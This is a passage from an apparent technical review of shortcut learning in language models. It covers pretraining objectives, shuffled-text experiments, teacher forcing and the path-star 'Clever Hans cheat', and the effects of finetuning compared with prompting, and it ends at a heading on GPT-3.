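L_next-sentence = −log p(c | A, B)

A passage picked at random is usually about something else, so a model can often answer by comparing topics.

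ELECTRA learned replaced-token detection. A second, smaller network fills the blank with a plausible word, such as "seen", and ELECTRA has to mark each word of "The doctor was seen by the actor" as original or replaced. The loss is

L_replaced = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x̃)

where x̃ is the altered sentence and rₜ says whether word t is a replacement. Every word counts towards this loss, whereas BERT's masked-word loss covers only about 15% of them.

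Next-word prediction goes from left to right. The model predicts "doctor" from "The", "was" from "The doctor", and so on:

L_next = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

When a next-word model predicts "paid", it has not yet seen "the actor". A theoretical paper, *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026), treats this as the only difference between idealized versions of the masked and next-word objectives. Under the masked objective, a model predicts the target from everything except the target itself, while under the next-word objective it uses only what comes before.

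A model can lower these losses by using any cue that helps with the prediction, including which words tend to occur together, just as it can with the finetuning loss. It isn't obvious from the formulas which objective would make a model rely less on word overlap after finetuning.

### BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA

Du and colleagues rely on results for Adversarial NLI (ANLI). In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) finetuned two sizes of each model on ANLI and three other NLI datasets. The table shows accuracy on ANLI, where guessing would score about 33%.

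| Model | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa | 50.5% | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA | 52.3% | 58.1% |

The order is the same at both sizes, but BERT and RoBERTa both predict masked words. Apart from next-sentence prediction, which RoBERTa lacks, they differ mainly in the scale of their training:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Wikipedia and books | The same, plus news, web pages and stories |
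| Amount | About 3.3 billion tokens | 160 GB, or about 30 billion words |
| Updates | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Sequences per update | 256 | About 8,000 |

RoBERTa processed about 16 times as many sequences as BERT. ELECTRA's objective differs from BERT's, but its large version was also trained on about ten times as much text.

ANLI is also a poor measure of shortcut learning. The models had trained on ANLI's training examples, so this was not an out-of-distribution test. Annotators also wrote the examples to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two, but never ELECTRA, so the examples target the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa.

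Prasad and colleagues studied a different question, whether the words that influence a model's answer are the ones people mention when they explain that answer. They looked at examples that the models got wrong. BERT-base matched the explanations best, although it had the lowest accuracy of the six models. Without a simple bag-of-words model, they found no significant correlation between ANLI accuracy and how well a model matched the explanations, so a higher ANLI score doesn't show that a model used better evidence.

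Du and colleagues also cite a lead of about 20 points on HANS for RoBERTa-base, but it shrinks to about 9 points with different finetuning code.

A fair comparison of pretraining objectives would hold the text, model size and training length fixed. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compares masked-word and next-word prediction this way, using models with 210 million to a billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. After finetuning, the masked models were generally better at classifying sentences and answering questions. The next-word models were ahead early in pretraining and remained as good or better at labelling individual words, for example as names.

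This rules out corpus size as an explanation for those differences. But the next-word models also had a causal mask during pretraining, so the objective was not the only change. The tests were standard ones, including MNLI, and the smaller versions of BERT improved on MNLI without relying any less on word overlap.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Another approach keeps the objective and removes something from the text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa-base on sentences whose words had been randomly shuffled so that none stayed in its original place, then finetuned it on normal sentences. A model can still learn from shuffled text that "doctor" and "hospital" often occur together, but it gets little direct evidence about grammar.

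The table compares this model with several controls on MNLI, PAWS and verb agreement. The verb agreement test, shown in the last column, involves no finetuning. The model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb when another noun separates the verb from its subject, so guessing would score 50%.

| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
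| Shuffled, with many four-word sequences intact | 83.8% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 71.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| Normal text, no position encodings | 63.4% | 57.2% | not reported |
| None | 65.7% | 56.6% | not reported |

Shuffling the words within each pretraining sentence lowered scores by only 3.5 points on MNLI and 4.8 on PAWS. Pretraining on randomly drawn words lowered them far more, so most of pretraining's benefit for these tasks came from learning which words appear together in a sentence.

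Either the tasks don't require word order, or the models learned to use it in finetuning. Sinha and colleagues tested these explanations by shuffling the finetuning data too. Accuracy hardly fell on Quora Question Pairs, and several models still scored above 80% on MNLI, but accuracy fell a lot on PAWS. Both explanations are therefore partly right. The PAWS scores are much higher than those Tu and colleagues reported because Sinha and colleagues trained their models on PAWS examples.

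The result shows that a model can do well on MNLI without having learned word order in pretraining, but not that an ordinary RoBERTa makes no use of word order. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the result as a sign that language models ignore syntax in such tasks. The verb test shows that ordinary pretraining teaches a good deal of grammar that shuffled pretraining doesn't.

The shuffled text also kept some information about word order. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before splitting rare ones into pieces for RoBERTa. The pieces of each word stayed together in the right order, so the model could learn that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also often kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

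Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using each model's internal representations of the words. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 82% of the time for the ordinary model, 66% for the shuffled one and 50% for the one without position encodings.

They also tested the models on eight harder tasks. Shuffling lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points on two of them, but by 8.1 points on the other six. On WinoGrande, the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, where guessing scores 50%. On the reading comprehension dataset ReCoRD, F1 fell from 73.5 to 61.1. Both datasets had been filtered to remove examples that simple cues could solve. So shuffling probably did little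 harm on MNLI partly because MNLI contains so many cues that don't depend on word order.

It is less clear how much the surviving traces of order helped with the standard tasks. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) found that a language model can often guess a sentence's order from its words alone, and that using the guessed order reduces accuracy on such tasks little or not at all. A model might therefore need few traces. But it cannot tell "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor" by guessing, because the two sentences contain the same words and are equally plausible.

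### More text, same objective

The amount of pretraining can change which features a model prefers, even when the objective stays the same. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

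They finetuned each model on 20 classification tasks in which a surface feature and a grammatical one both predicted the label perfectly. For example, in every positive sentence the main verb ended in "-ing" and "the" came before "a". Each test sentence then had only one of the two features. They also checked whether each model could learn each feature by itself, so that they could exclude cases where it couldn't detect one of them.

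Most models could detect nearly all the features, even after little pretraining, but they needed far more text to prefer the grammatical ones. Without counterexamples, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly chose the surface feature. RoBERTa-base chose the grammatical feature more consistently than any of them, though it still often chose the surface one.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training data with counterexamples to the surface rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule at between 0.1% and 0.3% counterexamples. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched. In one task, the grammatical rule was whether the sentence had an irregular past-tense verb, and the surface rule was whether it was in title case. RoBERTa-base learned the verb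 rule from 10 counterexamples in 10,000 training examples, while the models pretrained on a billion words needed 100.

The surface features were not equally tempting. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred title case to grammar.

The surface preference was still strong at 1 billion words and had weakened at 30 billion, and BERT's 3.3 billion tokens fall between the two. Extra text, rather than a different objective, could therefore explain some of RoBERTa's advantage over BERT. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the amount of text, because RoBERTa-base was also trained longer and on more varied text, and there was only one such model.

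### Five objectives on the same data

The cleanest test of the objective uses no pretraining on natural text. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial datasets that fit both a word-order rule and a grammatical rule. In one, the model turns "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?". It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary belongs to "sing".

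An earlier study, *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021), suggested that transformers learn the word-order rule. It trained transformers on the same kind of questions, and where the two rules give different answers, the models' median accuracy on the first word was 0.03%. But the study used only a sequence-to-sequence objective, in which one part of the network reads the statement and another learns to write the question.

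Ahuja and colleagues compared that objective with four others. The statement and question above, with punctuation and a marker between them, make a sequence of 21 tokens. Next-word prediction adds up the loss on all 21, and the sequence-to-sequence objective counts only the last ten:

L_next = −Σ_{i=1}^{21} log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

L_seq2seq = −Σ_{i=12}^{21} log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The five tasks were forming questions in English and in German, turning active sentences into passives, changing past tense to present, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The models had 12 to 25 million parameters, and each result averages five runs. A model that followed the word-order rule would score 100% on ordinary test examples and 0% on the disputed ones.

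| Objective | What the loss covers | Result on disputed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | The whole sequence | High on all five tasks |
| Prefix | The output only, in a single network | High on passives |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The output only, in a two-part network | High on tense |
| Classification | One label, such as the verb to move | No perfect run on any task |
| Fill in the blank | Chosen words, such as auxiliaries | No perfect run on any task |

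Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on ordinary test examples, so they differed in which rule they learned. Next-word prediction was also imperfect, averaging about 75% on English questions and on tense, with some runs at 100% and others well below.

The sequence-to-sequence result on tense may reflect another shortcut. In that dataset, the first noun was always the subject of the main verb, so a model could make the verb agree with the first noun without learning any grammar. A classifier recovered grammatical categories, such as singular noun, with 99% accuracy from the next-word model but only 50% from the sequence-to-sequence model.

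Architecture doesn't explain the main difference. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, also learned the grammatical rule for English questions with next-word prediction but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective. The advantage of next-word prediction over the prefix objective is less certain. With more layers, the prefix models matched the next-word models on German questions and passives, and three of five runs with 12 layers were perfect on English questions. Training on the input as well as the output seems to help models learn the grammatical rule more reliably, but it isn't always necessary.

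Next-word models also learn the word-order rule on the way to learning the grammatical one. After 15,000 of 300,000 training steps, one model got 30% of the disputed questions right. Ahuja and colleagues removed different sets of attention heads from it and obtained one smaller network that got all of them right and another that got none right. They could still find both kinds of network late in training. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the grammatical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a network that followed the word-order rule.

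### Why the grammatical rule can be simpler

Moving the first auxiliary seems simpler than finding the main verb, so a simplicity bias should favour the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this changes when a model has to predict every word, because it must then model whole sentences, and a grammar may be the most compact way to do that.

They tested this on the agreement task by writing grammars and scoring them with Bayes' rule:

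log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant

The first term is higher for a simpler grammar G, and the second is higher for a grammar that makes the data D more likely. Under the main settings, each extra phrase category halves one factor of p(G), and extra rules lower p(G) further.

A phrase-based grammar can use the same rules for every noun phrase, wherever it occurs in a sentence. A word-order grammar builds a sentence from left to right and makes each verb agree with the latest noun, so it has to repeat rules. For the more varied dataset, the word-order grammar needs 63 rules and the phrase-based grammar needs 38. The table also includes a grammar that lists every sentence pattern and one that lets any kind of word follow any other. Scores closer to zero are better.

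| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Word-order | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence patterns, the phrase-based grammar has the best total, and transformers trained on those patterns chose the grammatically correct main verb almost every time. With only 12 patterns, the any-order grammar has the best total because there is too little variety to justify a more complex one. Transformers trained on these 12 patterns chose the correct verb about half the time, so they preferred neither rule. Changing the number of layers didn't help.

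The account fits both cases, but they cover only two datasets. More varied sentences could favour the grammatical rule for another reason, such as being harder to memorize. The phrase-based grammar also beats the word-order one on both datasets, so the failure fits the theory only because the comparison includes the any-order grammar. Ahuja and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and don't claim that the transformers contain these grammars.

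### What applies to current next-word models

Most large language models now learn by predicting the next word. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA were not trained this way, so comparing them provides almost no evidence about whether next-word prediction encourages shortcuts.

The shuffling results don't transfer directly to next-word models either. Sinha and colleagues didn't test any, and a causal mask gives a network some information about word order even without position encodings. The results do matter for choosing tests, because two models can score similarly on a standard benchmark despite a large difference in how well they have learned grammar.

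The finding by Warstadt and colleagues probably matters more. Current models train on trillions of words, far more than RoBERTa had seen when it began to prefer grammatical features. But the features in that study were simple, and more text may not have the same effect on whether a model prefers, say, evidence over remembered facts.

Ahuja and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the current objective, though their models never saw natural text. It can't show that next-word prediction is better than BERT's objective, because their fill-in-the-blank models had a causal mask and blanks only at chosen words. They chose the words because hiding words at random worked badly even on ordinary test examples. They didn't test replaced-token detection.

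Models can develop a preference for grammatical rules without next-word prediction. T5 learned to restore missing stretches of text, and Mueller and Linzen found that its deeper versions often preferred grammatical rules. Next-word prediction also doesn't prevent shortcuts by itself, since Llama-2-7B learned that way and still adopted the overlap rule in Zhang and Pavlick's experiment. When developers finetune such models, they often compute the loss only on the answer, which makes finetuning more like the prefix objective than like next-word prediction on the whole text.

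## How next-token training can reward copying over planning

When a language model trains on questions and answers, it usually predicts each token of an answer from the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. The loss is the next-word loss described earlier, counted only on the answer's tokens. Teacher forcing is fast because a transformer can train on every position of the answer at once. But after training, the model has to continue from tokens it generated itself.

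In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token well. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier tokens of each answer during training, and these can make the rest easy to predict without solving the problem. Critics of next-token models often make a different argument, that errors build up during generation, which takes for granted that the model has learned to predict the next token well. If a model gets each token wrong with probability ε, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability (1 − ε)ᴸ. At an error rate of 1%, about 87% of 200-token answers contain a mistake.

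### A graph with two arms

Their test is a path-finding task on "path-star" graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead away from a start node. The smallest graphs they used have two arms and nine nodes, for example:

7 → 3 → 9 → 5 → 1

7 → 8 → 2 → 6 → 4

Suppose the model must find the path from 7 to 4. Its input lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

2 6, 7 3, 9 5, 6 4, 7 8, 5 1, 3 9, 8 2; start 7, goal 4

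The correct answer is 7 8 2 6 4. The table shows how a model could predict each token under teacher forcing.

| Token to predict | Answer tokens already revealed | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | None | Copy the start |
| 8 | 7 | Trace the path back from 4 to 6, 2 and 8 |
| 2 | 7 8 | Find the edge that begins with 8 |
| 6 | 7 8 2 | Find the edge that begins with 2 |
| 4 | 7 8 2 6 | Find the edge that begins with 6, or copy the goal |

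Only the 8 is hard to predict, because two edges begin with 7. A model that guesses between 3 and 8 and looks up everything else gets 90% of the tokens right in training but only half of the paths right when it generates them. With 20-node paths, it would get 97.5% of the tokens right and still half of the paths. All of its loss, ln 2 or about 0.69 per graph, comes from the one token it guesses.

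Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

This shortcut differs from word overlap and the others in two ways. Word overlap is a correlation in the dataset between the question and the answer, whereas the look-up connects one part of the answer to the next, and a model can use it in training only because teacher forcing reveals the earlier part. The look-up also has no counterexamples, because in every graph of this kind the edge that begins with the current node leads to the next one, so even unlimited data would not discourage the rule. The model then fails on new graphs from the same distribution as its training graphs, whereas a model that relies on word overlap would still do well on new examples from its own training distribution.

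Following edges is the right way to finish a path, but learning this easy rule does harm because it removes most of the training signal for a harder one. The same happens in gradient starvation.

### Training on 200,000 graphs

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of each shape, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent architecture. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large on new graphs of the same shape. Path length includes the start node.

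| Arms | Path length | Chance | Ordinary training | Follows a random arm to its end | Answer reversed | Earlier answer tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

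With ordinary training, accuracy was about 1/d for graphs with d arms. The small transformer and Mamba did no better, so the failure isn't specific to transformers. The models fitted their training data except on the 20-arm graphs, which were hard to train on. They had apparently memorized the first step for each training graph.

To look for the cheat, the researchers gave each model a randomly chosen first node and let it continue. Except on the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that node's arm to its end between 96% and 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Accumulated errors can't explain the low accuracy, because the models made almost none after the first step. But this test shows only that the models had learned to follow edges. A model that could also plan might do the same if forced onto the wrong arm. Experiments that change the training give better evidence about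 the cause.

The models solved the task when the answer was reversed. In the example, the model now has to write 4 6 2 8 7. Only one edge leads into each node, so the model can find each token after the goal with a single look-up. The models were still trained with teacher forcing, which evidently does no harm when the answer's order makes each step easy.

The other change, called teacherless training, kept the order but replaced the earlier answer tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol. The model must then predict 8, 2, 6 and 4 from the question alone. It has to go back one step from the goal to predict the 6, two steps to predict the 2, and three to predict the 8, so predicting the later tokens is an easier version of predicting the 8. On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes first.

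Hiding the tokens also makes the task harder, because the model has to work out the whole path internally before it writes anything. GPT-2 Large managed this on paths of up to 10 nodes, but not with 20 nodes or 20 arms. The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graphs, and Mamba on none. In most failures, the model couldn't fit its training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node after the start, which left the model nothing to look up, and it still performed at chance. So the cheat takes away the help that the later steps could have given, rather than making the first step harder than it would be in isolation.

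### Why a single token may teach too little

Bachmann and Nagarajan also give an argument for why the first step is so hard to learn alone. Suppose that solving a task takes l operations in a row, each from a set C of candidates. One candidate might be "find this node in the edge list and take the token before it", and another might take the token three places before it. Suppose also that a single wrong operation completely changes the first k tokens of the answer, and that the model learns from those k tokens only. A nearly correct procedure then earns no more credit than a useless one, so the learner has to try combinations, which takes time of at least the order of

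|C|ˡ

With 10 candidates, four operations give 10,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion.

They list several exceptions to the proposition. The learner may have seen the task before with its steps written out, or there may be few enough graphs to memorize. The path may be so short that the first node is the one before the goal. Or the learner may favour repeating one operation, which leaves only |C| possibilities. The last exception is a problem for their own example, because tracing a path repeats one operation. They describe their arguments as conceptual and not formally proved. Gradient descent also adjusts weights gradually instead of testing whole procedures, so the argument makes the difficulty plausible without showing that training must fail.

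Later experiments found a limit that depends on path length. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained models to give only the first node. They measured depth as the number of nodes on each arm after the start, so the nine-node example has a depth of four. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned graphs of depth three but not four. This result agrees with the earlier complete failure, since Bachmann and Nagarajan tested nothing shallower than four, although Xu, Jettkant and Ruis present it as a contradiction.

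Much larger models got only slightly further. Finetuned versions of Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o beat chance up to depth five, but no finetuned model did so at six. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could only prompt, reached seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off. After finetuning on shallower graphs, GPT-4o beat chance even at depth eight, so lack of capacity doesn't fully explain these limits. The model could carry out a procedure at depths where training had failed to teach it one.

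When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards before answering, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. The written path gives the model a target for every step, and the model can find each target with one look-up. Models that reason in text before they answer can therefore avoid this failure if they have learned which steps to write.

Some failures on these graphs have a cause other than the cheat. According to *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), before any training on the task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 graphs with 25 arms each, despite 16 attempts per graph. Choosing an arm at random on each attempt and following it would have solved about half. The researchers think the model's existing habits for finding paths led it to concentrate on a wrong arm.

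### Is the task too artificial?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the failure depends on unusual features of the task and is weak evidence about next-token training in general. Small transformers failed on nine-node graphs even after training on 100 million freshly generated examples. But several minor changes let them learn at least the smaller graphs, mostly with ordinary teacher forcing. These changes included training on arms of different lengths and choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm.

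Both changes add easier versions of the first step, but neither prevents the look-up. In the example, the 8 is one step back from the goal if the goal is 2, and two steps back if it is 6. A model can learn these cases first and build up to the full path. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it lacks such subproblems, and that blocking the cheat isn't necessary. Real training data probably contain problems of many lengths, so models trained on them may be less prone to this failure.

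Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the difficulty. In one experiment, the models had to write down the first and last node of every arm before giving the path. Listing these nodes requires no choice between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The hard part seems to be tracing an arm from one end to the other.

The rebuttal also has limits, since none of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs. When Frydenlund varied the goal but otherwise kept close to the original setup, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

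Ordinary models can even learn the original task if the loss covers the edge list as well as the answer. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained next-token transformers this way on up to 50 million graphs. Accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. The models probably learned to follow single edges at the first jump and learned the first step at the second. So a model can learn the look-up early and still learn to plan later. The models needed far more graphs when the loss covered only the answer. Ahuja and colleagues found that predicting the input also helped with grammar tasks, but it isn't clear why it helps here, where the edges are random.

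This is consistent with the point about unlimited data, because more graphs give the model more examples of the first step without making the look-up any less useful.

### Changing the order or the objective

If missing supervision causes the failure, restoring it should let the model solve the task on the same graphs. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed only the training text. In some examples, they inserted a later part of the path, between special markers, before the first step. For the nine-node graph, the answer might become 7 [6] 8 2 6 4. The model then learns to predict the 6, which is one step before the goal, before it has to choose between 3 and 8.

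They finetuned pretrained models on 200,000 examples with ordinary teacher forcing. On five-node paths with 2, 5 and 20 arms, accuracy rose from chance to 100%, even when the models wrote the path directly. On ten-node paths with two arms, accuracy stayed near 50% unless the models first wrote an intermediate part of the path, which raised it to 91% for the better version. Teacher forcing therefore causes the failure only when combined with the order in which the answer appears.

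Diffusion language models start with every position of the answer masked and can fill in the positions in any order. Trainin and colleagues found that these models needed far fewer training graphs than next-token models, and that they filled in the path from the goal backwards. The advantage disappeared when both kinds of model wrote the path in reverse, and also when both had to predict only the first step. The diffusion models had therefore found an order that didn't require looking ahead, rather than becoming better at it. Their training isn't always reliable. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports accuracy close to 100% on graphs with five arms, but some runs never learned the task.

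Multi-token prediction keeps the left-to-right order and adds targets further ahead. With k predictions at each position, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where T is the length of the sequence and m runs from 1 to k. With k = 2, a model that has seen only the 7 must predict both the 8 and the 2. It can't look up the 2 from the 8, because it hasn't seen the 8 yet.

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained models on 500,000 examples and found that this one extra prediction raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two arms and five-node paths. The models still generated one token at a time during testing, so the gain came from training.

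They then used binary trees, where every node on the way to the goal has two branches, so the model can't find the next step by looking it up. Next-token training now improved with more data, as expected if the cheat had been holding it back. But a tree also contains a smaller version of the same problem at each branch, so Frydenlund's explanation predicts the improvement equally well. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, which suggests it does more than block the cheat.

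Huang and colleagues propose that the extra prediction trains an early layer to find the goal, so a later layer can then find the node that leads to it. They prove that a simplified two-layer transformer learns this way, while next-token training at first pushes the early layer in the wrong direction. But the proof covers only three-node paths, which Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary models to learn easily.

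Multi-token prediction does not reliably fix this problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) again used 200,000 graphs and 100 labels. Multi-token models failed on at least one of the three graph shapes tested, even when they predicted far enough ahead to reach the goal. Training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token gave nearly 100% accuracy on all three. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token models with four predictions per position failed on graphs with five arms and five-node paths, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every path right.

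### Evidence beyond graphs

Outside path-finding, the size of the effect varies widely. Huang and colleagues trained models to find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Accuracy was 10.4% with next-token training and 87.5% with seven-token prediction. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the same change raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. These gains fit the claim that next-token training gives too little signal for early choices, but they don't show that the models learned a shortcut.

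Addition is a more familiar case. The first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the last. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when they hid the earlier digits of the answer, and from fewer still when they reversed the answer. They could not say exactly what the cheat would be. One possibility is that the leading digits make some later digits more likely.

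They also conjecture, but did not test, that models trained on novels will write contrived plots. A writer has to plan a twist before setting it up, but a model given the set-up can predict the twist without learning how the two were planned together.

Alternatives to next-token prediction have so far made little difference in general language modelling. Teoh and colleagues pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and averaged their accuracy over eight standard tests. Next-token prediction scored 58.8%, multi-token prediction 58.7%, and the best version of their method 59.2%. Most of these tests are multiple choice, so they would probably not reveal a weakness in planning.

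## Finetuning on labelled examples compared with prompting

Du and colleagues also name the finetuning process as a cause of shortcut learning. A pretrained model can attempt a task from a prompt alone, so researchers can compare its behaviour before and after it learns from labelled data.

A model that relies on word overlap after finetuning on MNLI may have learned this shortcut during finetuning or already had it from pretraining. Finetuning may also have weakened robust knowledge that the pretrained model had. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

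| Explanation | Overlap counterexamples before finetuning | Effect of finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning creates the shortcut | No sign of the shortcut | Accuracy falls if the labelled data favour the shortcut |
| Finetuning uncovers it | The model already fails | Little change |
| Finetuning weakens robust knowledge | The model does well | Accuracy falls even with balanced data, unless the weights stay close to their old values |

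### RoBERTa before and after finetuning

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) compared prompting RoBERTa-large with finetuning it on labelled examples. To prompt it, they put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis, as in "The managers near the scientist resigned? ___, the scientist resigned", and compared the model's probabilities for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". They then finetuned the same model on 16 to 512 examples per label, using five random samples of each size.

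The table gives median results for 512 examples per label. Scores for Quora Question Pairs (QQP) and PAWS are F1, and the others are accuracy. The Scramble test includes pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the nouns swapped.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
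| Finetuned | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Finetuned, with a penalty for moving the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |

Finetuning raised scores on every ordinary test set and lowered them on every challenge set. On the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, median accuracy reached 100% for entailed pairs and fell below 10% for non-entailed pairs. HANS scores also fell when three other prompts were used, and they fell in RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT.

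More examples usually mean more training steps, so Utama and colleagues also varied the number of passes through a fixed set. With the same number of steps, the model did better on HANS after training on 32 examples per label than on 512. The extra examples therefore mattered more than the extra steps. (Longer finetuning helped in the experiments of Tu and colleagues, but they used all of MNLI, which contains more counterexamples.)

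Based on counts by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, a random sample of 512 MNLI pairs per label should contain about nine pairs with full word overlap, eight entailed and one not. Eight pairs seem too few to teach a new rule from scratch, so the model probably also learned from partial overlap, or already tended to treat overlapping sentences as having the same meaning.

### Lost knowledge or a changed threshold

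Utama and colleagues conclude that finetuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining. To preserve it, they added a penalty for moving the weights:

L = αL_finetuning + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* its pretrained value. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α rises during training so that the penalty fades. The penalty recovered 5 to 8 points on the challenge sets and lowered scores on the ordinary ones by less than 2 points. This fits the idea that finetuning weakens knowledge. But a penalty on changing the weights also makes it harder to learn a new shortcut, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

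Accuracy can also fall without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability of entailment to entailed pairs and 40% to counterexamples. With a threshold of 50%, it classifies both correctly. If finetuning raises these probabilities to 95% and 85%, the model answers "entailment" every time and gets every counterexample wrong, although it still assigns entailed pairs a higher probability. Checking for this difference would distinguish an overall rise in probabilities from lost knowledge.

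The prompted model's resistance to the shortcut may also be partly due to the decision threshold. Utama and colleagues added the probabilities of "Maybe" and "No" to get the probability of non-entailment, so a model with no preference among the three words would label every pair as non-entailment, getting every counterexample right and every entailed pair wrong. RoBERTa's overall accuracy of 62.6% on HANS shows that it could distinguish some pairs, but not many.

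Finetuning does not have to destroy the knowledge. After Min and colleagues added some swapped sentences to MNLI, BERT got most of the overlap counterexamples right. The effect of finetuning therefore depends partly on what the labelled data contains.

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, reduced reliance on a shortcut after finetuning had finished. They took the change in each weight matrix,

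ΔW = W_finetuned − W_base

split it into directions ordered by strength, and kept only the strongest. They tested three instruction-tuned models on four classification datasets. On CivilComments, this reduced the gap caused by the spurious correlation by up to five times and cost less than 2 points of accuracy. Keeping random directions or the weakest ones did not explain the result. Finetuning had evidently added much of the shortcut in these models, and they could still do the task after losing part of it. Sun and Troitskii call the evidence preliminary.

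### GPT-3 and the effect of model size

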